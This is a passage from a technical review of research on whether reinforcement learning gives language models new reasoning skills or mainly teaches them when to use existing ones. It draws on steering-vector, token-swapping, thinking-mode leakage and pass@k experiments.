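|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a word | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
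| After a simple statement | 1.8 | 0 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Before a long calculation | 2.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

The vector adds 2 everywhere. This makes the neuron, which otherwise never responds, respond most strongly where the step would help most, following a ranking that was already in the base model's signal.

If the reward-trained vectors work like this, the base model already contains some information about when to reason, as well as how. Reasoning training would then mostly make the model more likely to act on signals it already has. This would also fit the backtracking experiments by Ward, Lin and colleagues, in which the base model represented something that comes before backtracking but didn't act on it.

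Sinii and colleagues also trained small LoRA adapters, whose push can change from token to token, so comparing them with the constant vectors gives a rough idea of how much timing could add. On GSM8K, the adapters scored 2.7 to 5.5 points higher than the vectors for the three base models, and within 2.5 points of full training. Their advantage over the vectors is small compared with the total gain from steering, and some of it may come from having more parameters.

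In the hybrid's controls, steering at random positions removed most or all of the recovery. This shows that the hybrid's vectors need good timing, but it does not show that the base model lacks good timing. Venhoff and colleagues had trained each category vector for one kind of position, so it could easily do harm elsewhere. Reward-trained vectors are applied at every position during training, so they have to work at all of them. The bias vector in the 2025 hybrid, which was also the same for every kind of step, closed 58% of the gap by itself.

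A more serious doubt is whether these tasks need much timing. Base models are pretrained on many worked solutions, so once an answer begins with "To solve this problem, we first", ordinary next-word prediction may be enough to continue it in a sensible order. A vector that gets the first few words right and prevents the model from stopping early could then account for much of the gain. The base model would still supply the order of the steps, but timing the steps of a textbook solution is easier than noticing that something has gone wrong.

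None of the studies of reward-trained vectors reports how often the steered models reconsider their work. Zhao and colleagues got base models to reflect more, but they used a rule to insert "wait". In the rank-1 adapter, the component that responded to "Wait" has a strength that varies by token and was trained on R1's solutions. The evidence that base models can time their own reasoning is therefore much stronger for ordinary steps than for backtracking.

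Explicitly choosing when to steer can also help models that have already learned to reason. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain Qwen3 thinking models were about the next token at the start of each reasoning step. If the uncertainty was unusually high, they steered the model throughout that step with a vector chosen to suit its current state. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 63.3% to 70.0%. Another language model had helped build the vectors by judging which sample steps made progress, but it was not used while the steered model wrote its answers.

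A direct test would record every position where reward-trained constant vectors change a base model's most likely next token, then compare these positions with those where an RL-trained thinking model's predictions differ from the same base model's. If the two sets largely matched, most of the timing that the hybrid gets from its thinking model would already be available in the base model.

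## Swapping tokens and switching modes

Steering shows only indirectly what reasoning training adds, because the result depends on how good the vectors are. A more direct method is to have one model write the text while another supplies the next token at selected positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) found that taking about 38 tokens per answer from an RL-trained model raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, matching the RL-trained model.

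### How few predictions change

Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions of it, SimpleRL and DAPO, named after their training recipes. DAPO's recipe puts looser limits on how far training can move the model, and it produced the stronger reasoner. Both the base model and the RL-trained model read the same RL-written solutions. At each position, the researchers measured how much the two sets of next-token probabilities differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

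JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for a token, and the sums run over all tokens. The result is 0 if the models give every token the same probability, and log 2 ≈ 0.69 if no token has a nonzero probability under both.

On AIME 2024, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. The sampling method raises these figures a little, because the models sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. If one model gives a token 75% and the other gives it 99%, the divergence counts as exactly zero. But the pattern was similar with the full probabilities.

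The differences were largest at the start of an answer, with a smaller rise at the end. Where the models clearly diverged, the RL-trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

The researchers also gave the same base model supervised training on 42,000 samples from a dataset distilled from R1. This training changed many more predictions throughout the answer and more often favoured tokens that had low probability under the base model. The disagreement rates in the hybrid experiments showed the same contrast.

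### Cross-sampling in both directions

To test whether these few positions matter, Meng and colleagues used a method they call cross-sampling, in which one model writes the answer but the next token comes from the other model wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold. After a set number of these draws, the first model finishes the answer alone. In the forward direction, the base model writes and the RL-trained model supplies some tokens. The models swap roles in the reverse direction. The counts below exclude draws where both models would have produced the same token.

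| Benchmark | RL version | Main writer | Tokens replaced per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RL-trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RL-trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
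| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RL-trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RL-trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

Accuracy rose or fell steadily with the number of replacements, so the gain doesn't depend on a single token. Inserting DAPO's tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly. The curves had the same shape for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, which is useful because much of the other evidence comes from Qwen.

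The forward result is stronger than the reverse one. In the reverse direction, the inserted base tokens mostly looked sensible, yet about 30 of them eliminated SimpleRL's gain. This could mean that the gain depends on those positions, or that switching models mid-sentence disrupts the reasoning, whichever model supplies the inserted tokens. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell below the base model's score, which hints that switching itself does some damage, although the benchmark has only 30 problems. Inserting the RL-trained model's own second choices at the same positions would be a good control.

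Early tokens seem to have a large effect on performance. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reduces an RL update to rank 1, keeping only the main direction of change in each weight matrix. In one experiment, a model with this reduced update wrote the first 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, and the base model wrote the rest. Together, they came close to the fully trained model's performance.

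### What an inserted token carries

Cross-sampling is a weaker test of the "when" answer than steering, because the second model's tokens enter the solution, which never happens in the hybrid system. An inserted number can correct the arithmetic, and a word like "symmetry" could reveal the idea that solves the problem.

In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested four pairs of models, replacing the base model's token at every position where the RL-trained model preferred a different one, which was 1% to 4% of positions. On MATH-500, the result matched the RL-trained model exactly for all four pairs. This was guaranteed because both models always chose their most likely token, so the replacements reproduced the RL-trained model's text word for word.

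The same would be true of any two models, including the distilled pairs for which steering recovered little. Token swapping therefore can't distinguish a model that learned new skills from one that only learned when to use the skills it had, unless the swaps are few and the tokens carry little information.

Choosing among a base model's top three tokens conveys at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so 38 such choices can convey up to about 60 bits. An AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, takes only about 10. The swaps could therefore carry much more information than timing alone, though they almost certainly don't spell out the answer.

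In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues came closest to separating the two. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and an RL-trained version that begins nearly every answer with "Alright". On 120 AIME problems, they added the RL-trained model's help in stages:

| Help given to the base model | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 0% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.23% | 35% |
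| The same, plus the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| The same opening, plus the RL-trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.44% | 91% |

"Alright" contains no mathematics, so the first third of the gain must come from something the base model could already do. The word may work like the "To" that a last-layer steering vector promotes. In the third row, the RL-trained model only selects the positions, and the base model uses its most probable token there instead of sampling. This adds 1.5 points, and using the RL-trained model's tokens adds another 3.7. So after the opening, most of the gain came from the choice of tokens, and less from identifying where that choice mattered.

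This is a narrower kind of timing than the hybrid's, since marking a position doesn't specify what kind of step should follow. Still, it's a problem for a simple version of the "when" answer. Another problem is that inserting "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later tokens, even though the RL-trained model writes the word about 19 times as often as its base.

The base model's own entropy may be enough to find the positions. Akgül and colleagues inserted the RL-trained model's tokens wherever the base model's entropy was high, without checking whether the two models disagreed. For one 7-billion-parameter pair this matched the RL-trained model, and for the others it closed some or most of the gap. The base model's uncertainty thus shows roughly where the choice of token matters, and RL mainly changes which token it chooses there. As a control, they inserted random tokens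 from the base model's top 20, which gave no improvement, but this is a weak control because most of the top 20 will often be poor continuations.

They then dropped the RL-trained model. They collected a few hundred of the base model's solutions and trained the base model, only at high-entropy positions, to prefer tokens from correct solutions over tokens from wrong ones. Across three model families, this matched or beat full RL on mathematics benchmarks. The base model evidently made the right choices at these positions often enough to learn from its own solutions, once someone had marked which were correct.

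*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports that the clearest disagreements for Qwen3-0.6B fall on about 8% of tokens, mostly early in the answer. Planning-related tokens became 17 times as likely when the reasoning model helped. That fits the results for the RL hybrids, where planning and calculating accounted for much more of the steering than backtracking did.

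### Leakage between modes

Dual-mode models, which can answer with or without a visible reasoning trace, allow another test that needs no category vectors. The two modes use the same weights and differ only in the prompt. In Qwen3 models, the prompt for non-thinking mode includes an empty, already closed thinking section, so the model goes straight to its answer.

The thinking and non-thinking modes were never fully separate. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) counted 646 uses of "wait" in Qwen3-8B's non-thinking answers to AIME 2024, before any further training. Developers often apply RL to the non-thinking mode to improve quick answers, and two studies from autumn 2026 found that much of the improvement comes from thinking behaviour leaking into that mode.

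In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode. The largest, Qwen3-8B, improved from 17% to 43% accuracy on 90 AIME problems. Its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its use of words and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer. The original model scores 74% in thinking mode.

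Such changes could accompany a new skill as easily as an old one, so the researchers intervened in three places.

They first exaggerated the change that RL made to the weights. If W₀ is the original model and ΔW is that change, they ran W₀ + cΔW with c above 1. Accuracy rose to 72% but never passed the thinking mode's 74%. At c = 3, about half the answers also contained the marker that closes a thinking section. Neither the prompt nor the reward required it, and the original model never wrote it in 1,260 non-thinking answers. The marker appeared once in each of these answers, typically 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in thinking mode. This is hard to explain unless the update moves the model towards its existing thinking mode. The accuracy ceiling is weaker evidence, since weights pushed that far outside their normal range could fail for other reasons.

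The researchers next swapped activations between the two models. They ran the original model on the same text with each of the two prompts and found eight directions per layer that capture the main differences. While the RL-trained model wrote, they replaced its activations along these directions with the original model's and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, which removed 75% of the RL-trained model's gain over the original. The opposite swap raised the original model's accuracy from 18.9% to 30.0%, or 50% of the gain. Swapping along eight directions chosen for their general variation removed 22% of the gain and transferred 25%, and swapping along eight random directions did very little. The full gain is 40 answers out of 180, so all these shares are rough.

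The third intervention targeted attention heads, the only route by which the empty thinking section can affect the answer. When the researchers blocked attention to that section in the 5% of heads that attend to it most, the original model's activations moved 78% of the way to thinking mode. Blocking it in the same number of random heads moved them 3% of the way. The researchers then copied the outputs of single heads from the RL-trained model into the original. One head, among those that attend most to the empty section, produced 44% of the activation shift caused by RL. RL seems to have weakened the signal that thinking is already over. These tests used fixed text, so they show a change in the model's internal state but not whether its accuracy changed.

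Rewarding correct answers moved the model towards thinking mode because, among attempts at the same question, the correct ones resembled thinking-mode text slightly more than the wrong ones. A single training step based on that difference produced the shift, and shuffling the rewards within each group of attempts removed it.

### Adding and removing the thinking direction

In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) used ordinary steering and covered more kinds of training (RL, supervised training and a form of self-distillation) on two Qwen3 models and MiniCPM4.1-8B. Their vector is a difference of means, the average activation in thinking mode minus the average in non-thinking mode, taken at layer 20 of the original model.

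Adding this one vector at every token raised the untrained model's non-thinking accuracy 92% to 110% as much as the best training run did. It closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between the non-thinking and thinking modes. As with the reward-trained constant vectors, no second model chose when to steer.

They also subtracted the vector from trained models, by exactly the amount that training had moved each one along it. The share of the gain that disappears is the leakage ratio:

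λ = (trained accuracy − accuracy after subtraction) / (trained accuracy − original accuracy)

If training raises accuracy from 20% to 50% and the subtraction lowers it to 35%, λ is 15/30, or 50%. Across nine successful training runs, λ ranged from 42% to 79%. In two failed runs, training had moved the models away from thinking mode and made them worse, and undoing that movement improved them. If the intervention simply damaged the text, it should have made these models worse too.

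The rest of the gain may also be leakage rather than a new skill, because one direction may not capture all of it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues removed only 22% of the gain with a single direction and needed eight to remove 75%. They derived their directions from identical text under two prompts. Liu and Honavar instead averaged over what the model writes in each mode, so their vector also reflects the difference between long deliberation and short answers.

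Like the hybrid experiments, these results support the idea that RL can raise accuracy by making existing reasoning easier to access. But the dual-mode models had already learned their thinking mode in earlier reasoning training, so leakage is weak evidence of what pretraining alone provides.

Supervised training can evidently also reactivate reasoning that the model has already learned. In Liu and Honavar's study, λ was near 0.5 for RL and near 0.6 for supervised training. This conflicts with the hybrid's much higher recovery for RL-trained models, which suggested that only RL relies on existing skills. The effect of training may depend less on the method than on how familiar the training text is to the model.

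### Distilled and RL-trained models compared

Other researchers have compared the two kinds of thinking model without combining them with a base model. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, asked models for facts such as the meaning of a medical code. A model that can't recall a code directly may still find it by working down from the chapter to the group to the procedure. They tested four versions of Qwen2.5-32B with a plain question and with a prompt that told the model to work through the hierarchy:

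| Version | Plain question | Guided through the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.1% | 40.4% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 37.5% | 44.7% |
| Instruction-tuned | 37.9% | 46.9% |
| Reasoning | 48.2% | 50.5% |

The guiding prompt alone closes 70% of the gap between the base model's score and the reasoning model's plain score, so much of the knowledge was already in the base model. This is consistent with the hybrid results for RL, though the match isn't exact because the reasoning model is a public release whose training may have combined several methods.

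The researchers then read 40 of the distilled model's wrong answers. In 80% of them, the model wrote words like "wait" but never gave up its first guess. In the rest, it moved between several answers before settling on a wrong one. This supports the earlier suspicion that counting "wait" overstates real backtracking. But a sample of wrong answers will contain few successful corrections, and the researchers don't report the same count for an RL-trained model of the same size.

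How closely distilled reasoning resembles the teacher's depends on the measure. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represented each solution as a tree of partial results and a record of how the model moved around it by calculating, verifying or backtracking. On MATH-500, distillation raised the similarity between Qwen2.5-14B's pattern of moves and R1's from 0.77 to 0.88. The similarity between the shapes of their trees hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.73. The distilled models' individual attempts within a solution did not succeed more often either.

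Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, studied how models divide their effort between problems by correlating the length of their reasoning on each item with R1's. The correlation averaged 0.32 for six distilled models and 0.39 for comparable models without distillation, a difference that could be chance. The drop was clearer when reasoning length was correlated with human reaction times, from 0.53 in the comparison models to 0.34 in the distilled ones, while R1 reached 0.64. The comparison models were instruction-tuned, so the study doesn't test distilled models against base models.

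Both studies could be right despite their apparent disagreement, because a student could copy the way R1 alternates between calculating and checking without learning which problems need more of it. In the terms of the hybrid experiments, distillation would then have taught the student the form of the steps but done a poor job of teaching when to use them.

This differs from Venhoff and colleagues' account, in which distillation installs new reasoning mechanisms. Either account could explain the hybrid's low recovery. The distilled models must have learned something useful by imitation, since distillation greatly improved their mathematics. But looking up a code is a different task from solving an equation, and the models may have learned more about solving equations from R1's solutions.

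Another experiment by Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues suggests why supervised training and RL differ. They trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B on rare facts, then tested it on common facts it had previously failed to recall. Supervised training on the correct answers recovered 1.0% of these, and RL recovered 10.1%. Supervised training on the model's own correct attempts recovered 2.4% when the attempts came from before training, but 9.6% when the model kept producing new ones as it learned. On this task, at least, RL's advantage came almost entirely from training the model on its own new attempts, which doesn't happen when a model is trained on a fixed set of R1's solutions.

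## Whether recovered performance shows that the skill was already there

From their accuracy figures, Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation also teaches it new ones. Getting from the figures to that conclusion takes five premises:

1. A steering vector can only strengthen abilities the base model already has.
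2. The thinking model doesn't pass the answer to the base model through its choice of where and how to steer.
3. If steering recovers little, the thinking model has learned skills that the base model lacks.
4. Choosing the next step is separate from being able to carry it out.
5. What holds for school and competition mathematics holds for other reasoning too.

### Can a vector add something new?

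The case for the first premise is that vectors are too small to hold a skill. Morris and colleagues trained a single number and raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K by about 4 points. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, which is too few to encode how to do arithmetic, so the arithmetic must come from the model's own weights.

But small changes can make a network compute something it didn't compute before. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W and adds a constant b (its bias), then

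W(h + v) + b = Wh + (b + Wv)

Adding v to the input therefore has the same effect as changing the bias, which ordinary training also does. The match is only approximate in real networks because they rescale h first. Suppose a neuron fires when two signals, each 0 or 1, add up to more than 1.5. It fires only if both signals are on, so it computes "A and B". The steering vector (0.5, 0.5) raises every sum by 1. The neuron now fires if either signal is on, so it computes "A or B", which it did not compute before steering.

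Optimising a vector is thus a small amount of training, so "already there" can only mean "reachable with a small change". The smaller the change, the stronger the evidence that the skill was already there. A prompt with worked examples is a good test because it involves no training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small Qwen2.5 model. On GSM8K, the examples raised accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, closing 97% of the gap to the 76.0% reached after RL. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, closing 36% of the gap to the 61.4% reached after RL.

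Even if a vector only strengthens something old, it may not be strengthening reasoning. Du and colleagues also tracked which sparse autoencoder components became more active during a short RL run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They were mostly components for line breaks, new steps, answer markers and arithmetic operators. The researchers then added those directions to the model as it was before RL:

| Measure | Before RL | Steered | After RL |
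|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Required format used | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Right answer in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |

Steering matched RL on the first measure, mainly because the model started putting its answers in the required format. The differences in the last row are within the noise. According to the paper's summary, steering recovers around 80% of RL's gain, but most of that gain came from formatting. This is less of a problem for the hybrid study because a language model graded its answers and could accept a correct one in any format.

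### Could the thinking model pass the answer through?

Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors, applied to a small share of tokens, carry too little information to produce correct answers by manipulating tokens. A simple count doesn't support this. Suppose an answer has 900 tokens and the hybrid steers 12% of them, or 108. The pattern of steered and unsteered positions can carry up to

900 × H(0.12) ≈ 476 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

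With ten categories, the choice of category adds at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits at each steered position, or 359 bits across all of them. This brings the total to about 835 bits, enough to encode roughly 100 characters of plain text, while an AIME answer needs only about 10 bits.

This is an upper limit, and the real figure is probably far lower, because nobody designed the steering pattern as a code and the base model would have to decode it. However, the vectors and the strength network were trained to turn a category and its context into the thinking model's next token, which is a kind of decoding.

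A leak could also be much simpler than a code. Suppose the answers are single digits, and the base model's first choice is right on 60% of problems and its second choice on another 20%. A thinking model that is always right disagrees exactly when the first choice is wrong. If steering switches the base model to its second choice in those cases, accuracy rises to 80%. This closes half the gap with one bit per problem, without improving the base model's reasoning.

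The thinking model also passes on information during training. These are the trained numbers for a base model with a hidden size of 5,120, such as Qwen2.5-32B, and 15 categories:

| Part | Calculation | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Category vectors | 15 × 5,120 | 76,800 |
| Strength network, shared step | 5,120 × 512 + 512 | 2,621,952 |
| Strength network, category steps | 15 × (512 + 1) | 7,695 |
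| Total | | 2,706,447 |

The vectors make up less than 3% of the total, which is itself under 0.01% of the model's size. The full set can't contain the test answers, because the test problems weren't in the training data, but it is large enough to hold many of the thinking model's habits. Venhoff and colleagues reply that the network only determines how strongly to steer, and that the autoencoder still selects the category. But strength alone can change the next word, as in the earlier example with "Let's" and "Wait".

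The controls don't settle whether the base model already had the skill. Recovery fell sharply when the researchers randomised the categories or the positions, but we would expect this whether those choices carry timing or hints about the answer, since randomising them destroys both. The random vectors show that the learned directions matter, but they would also matter if they helped the model decode hints.

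A better control would remove the thinking model from the test. The researchers could train a small classifier to predict the position and category from the base model's activations alone, then use it to steer on new problems. If recovery stayed high, answers leaked from the thinking model couldn't explain it. An option that takes less work is to use the thinking model to select the steering only once per sentence, at the first token. With 45 sentences and 11 options (ten categories or no steering), the ceiling on leaked information falls to about 156 bits, and the thinking model can no longer be used to steer the base model away from a digit in the middle of a calculation. Measuring how often the hybrid solves problems that the thinking model gets wrong would also help, since there is no correct answer to leak on those problems.

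The constant vectors trained by reward produced large gains with no thinking model present, so steering can work without a leak. This makes it more plausible that much of the hybrid's recovery is real, but it doesn't show how much.

### Does low recovery mean new skills?

When Venhoff and colleagues introduce their method, they say that low recovery suggests the thinking model learned something their construction cannot represent. This is a weaker claim than saying the base model lacks the skill, because a base model might have a skill that no fixed vector brings out.

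Du and colleagues seem to have found a case of this. They identified a set of autoencoder components that an RL-trained model seems to need for arithmetic. Switching them off lowered its accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500, while switching off a comparison set of formatting components changed almost nothing. But turning up the arithmetic components in the pre-RL model gained only 6 points, while RL gained about 34.

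That is a recovery of about 18%, close to what the hybrid achieves with the two larger distilled models. Du and colleagues propose an explanation for this low recovery that doesn't require RL to have taught the model new arithmetic. The components were already active in the earlier model, but their activity faded as the answer went on, whereas the RL-trained model kept it up. On this account, RL taught the model to sustain a computation it could already start, and a simple push doesn't reproduce that change.

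The low recovery for distilled models could have a similar cause. It is evidence that they learned new skills only to the extent that the vectors reliably find skills the base model already had. The Llama-based pair gives a reason to doubt this, because the hybrid did not improve on that base model's GSM8K performance, while reward-trained vectors improved it a lot.

### What many attempts show

Repeated sampling tests a base model without vectors or a thinking model. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but got right after RL. They had the original model try each problem 64 times, sampling its tokens at random. It succeeded in 23.5% of attempts and solved all 29 problems at least once.

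The share of problems solved at least once in k attempts is called pass@k. For a problem on which each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%, because the base model nearly always solves the second problem at least once in 128 attempts.

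Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. To check for lucky guesses, they read the base model's successful solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those where under 5% of its attempts were correct. At least one solution had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and for five of six on AIME 2024, leaving out one ambiguous case. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reported the same crossover for Qwen3-14B, where RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

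By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This result is the best support for the claim that distillation adds new skills, because it doesn't depend on the quality of any steering vector.

The main objection is that RL can exceed the base model's abilities if it runs long enough. Du and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025) for this view, and their own results support it. When they continued training for 2,000 steps, accuracy, counting answers in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model learned more than formatting. But they didn't test whether the original model could solve the additional problems given many attempts. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@256 kept falling as training continued, so longer training doesn't always help.

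*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) objects that the total number of solvable problems can hide gains on individual ones. During standard RL, some problems that a base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. On this evidence, RL does add something to the base model, even when the total falls.

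Scale may matter too. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RL to a base model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. If this is typical of very large models, RL first widens the range of problems they can solve and then makes them solve those problems more reliably.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a larger improvement by adding a little distillation to RL. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran RL. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points with this method and fell by 0.5 points with RL without the teacher. The teacher's solutions help because a model learns nothing from RL on a problem if all its attempts fail.

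Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. A base model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so it could probably solve some of the "unsolvable" problems, but only rarely. But Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. Solving a problem once in a thousand tries is also of limited use to someone who can't check the answers.

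The replies make a good case that RL can sometimes teach a model to solve problems that its base model doesn't solve in a few hundred attempts. But Yue and colleagues' description seems right for many ordinary training runs, including the teacher-free runs in Cai and colleagues' study. Most of the gain in these runs comes from more reliably solving problems that the base model could already solve occasionally.

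### Is choosing a step different from knowing how?

If a base model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, it can evidently carry out every step of that solution. It usually fails, perhaps because it chooses the wrong step at some point. Choosing the right steps may be most of what we mean by reasoning, though the "when" answer describes it as a problem of timing.

A calculus student may substitute, integrate by parts or split a fraction correctly whenever a teacher names the method, and still fail most integrals because they can't tell which method to use. Few teachers would say that this student already knows how to integrate. Making better choices can also greatly increase how often a model succeeds. If a solution needs 20 good choices in a row and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about 1% of the time. At 95%, it succeeds about 36% of the time.

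The distinction between knowing how to do a step and knowing when to do it also depends on the size of a step. Any language model can write any token, so if each token is a step, a model only needs to learn when to write each one. If a whole proof is one step, a model that can't produce the proof doesn't know how to do that step. Venhoff and colleagues define a reasoning mechanism as a single operation, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. Even at that level, a category like "Performing Calculations" includes both adding two numbers and much harder calculations.

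The token-swapping experiments have the same problem. Where RL clearly changed a prediction, the new top token was usually among the base model's top three. However, *Sparse but Critical* cautions that the rarer cases, in which RL promoted an unlikely token, may still matter for the improvement. Such a token could begin an approach that the base model almost never tries, which would be hard to describe as a change in "timing".

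The "when" answer is easier to defend if it claims only that the base model can carry out each kind of step when something prompts it to. To test this narrower claim directly, an experimenter could stop a base model partway through a solution, ask it to check the last calculation, and grade only the check. If it did as well as the thinking model, it already had the skill of checking. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues ran a crude version of this test when they appended "wait" to base models' answers, and accuracy barely improved. The narrower claim therefore looks better supported for calculating and planning than for checking.

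### Beyond mathematics

Venhoff and colleagues tested their hybrids only on mathematics. They learned the reasoning categories from questions in many subjects, and one of the ten categories for Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B is "Legal Findings and Conclusions". But they acknowledge that the categories lean towards mathematics, which makes the hybrids hard to test on other subjects.

School mathematics is a favourable case for the view that the skills were already there. Pretraining data contains many worked solutions, and Qwen models appear to have memorised some of the test problems. The benchmarks are also easy by current standards. *Ring-Zero* lists a score of 98.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on AIME 2026, a much harder test than MATH500. For the larger RL-trained models, the hybrid recovers a smaller share of the gap on MATH500 than on the easier GSM8K, and worked examples in the prompt also close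 much less of the gap on MATH500. We should expect the share to fall further on problems that are hard for today's models.

Yue and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for code. They found the same crossover on programming benchmarks, where guessing is not a concern because a program has to pass a set of tests. However, the starting models in these experiments were instruction-tuned or distilled, so the result is weaker evidence about pretraining.

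Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. They trained teachers with RL and ordinary LoRA adapters. They then trained students with TinyLoRA adapters on the students' own answers, using the teachers' feedback on each token. The students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' performance. This suggests that improvements from RL can fit into a very small change outside mathematics too. It also shows that learning from a teacher doesn't always require a large change, at least when the student trains on its own answers.

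Findings about a model's internals may carry over less well to other subjects. The arithmetic components that Du and colleagues identified were also active during logic problems. Switching them off lowered the GSM8K score by 30 points in one test, but had almost no effect on logic or school science questions. A component that seems to do general reasoning in a mathematics experiment may therefore only do arithmetic.

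The existing evidence applies least to long agent tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large program, where the model has to respond to error messages and test results that depend on its own earlier actions. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL with this kind of interaction might produce abilities that RL on single answers does not.

The hybrid method would also be hard to apply to such tasks, because it departs from the thinking model's choices more times as the output gets longer. At the rates in the earlier example (12% of tokens steered, 90% of those matching), it would depart about 1,200 times in a task of 100,000 tokens. The hybrid could easily fail such a task even if the base model had every skill required.
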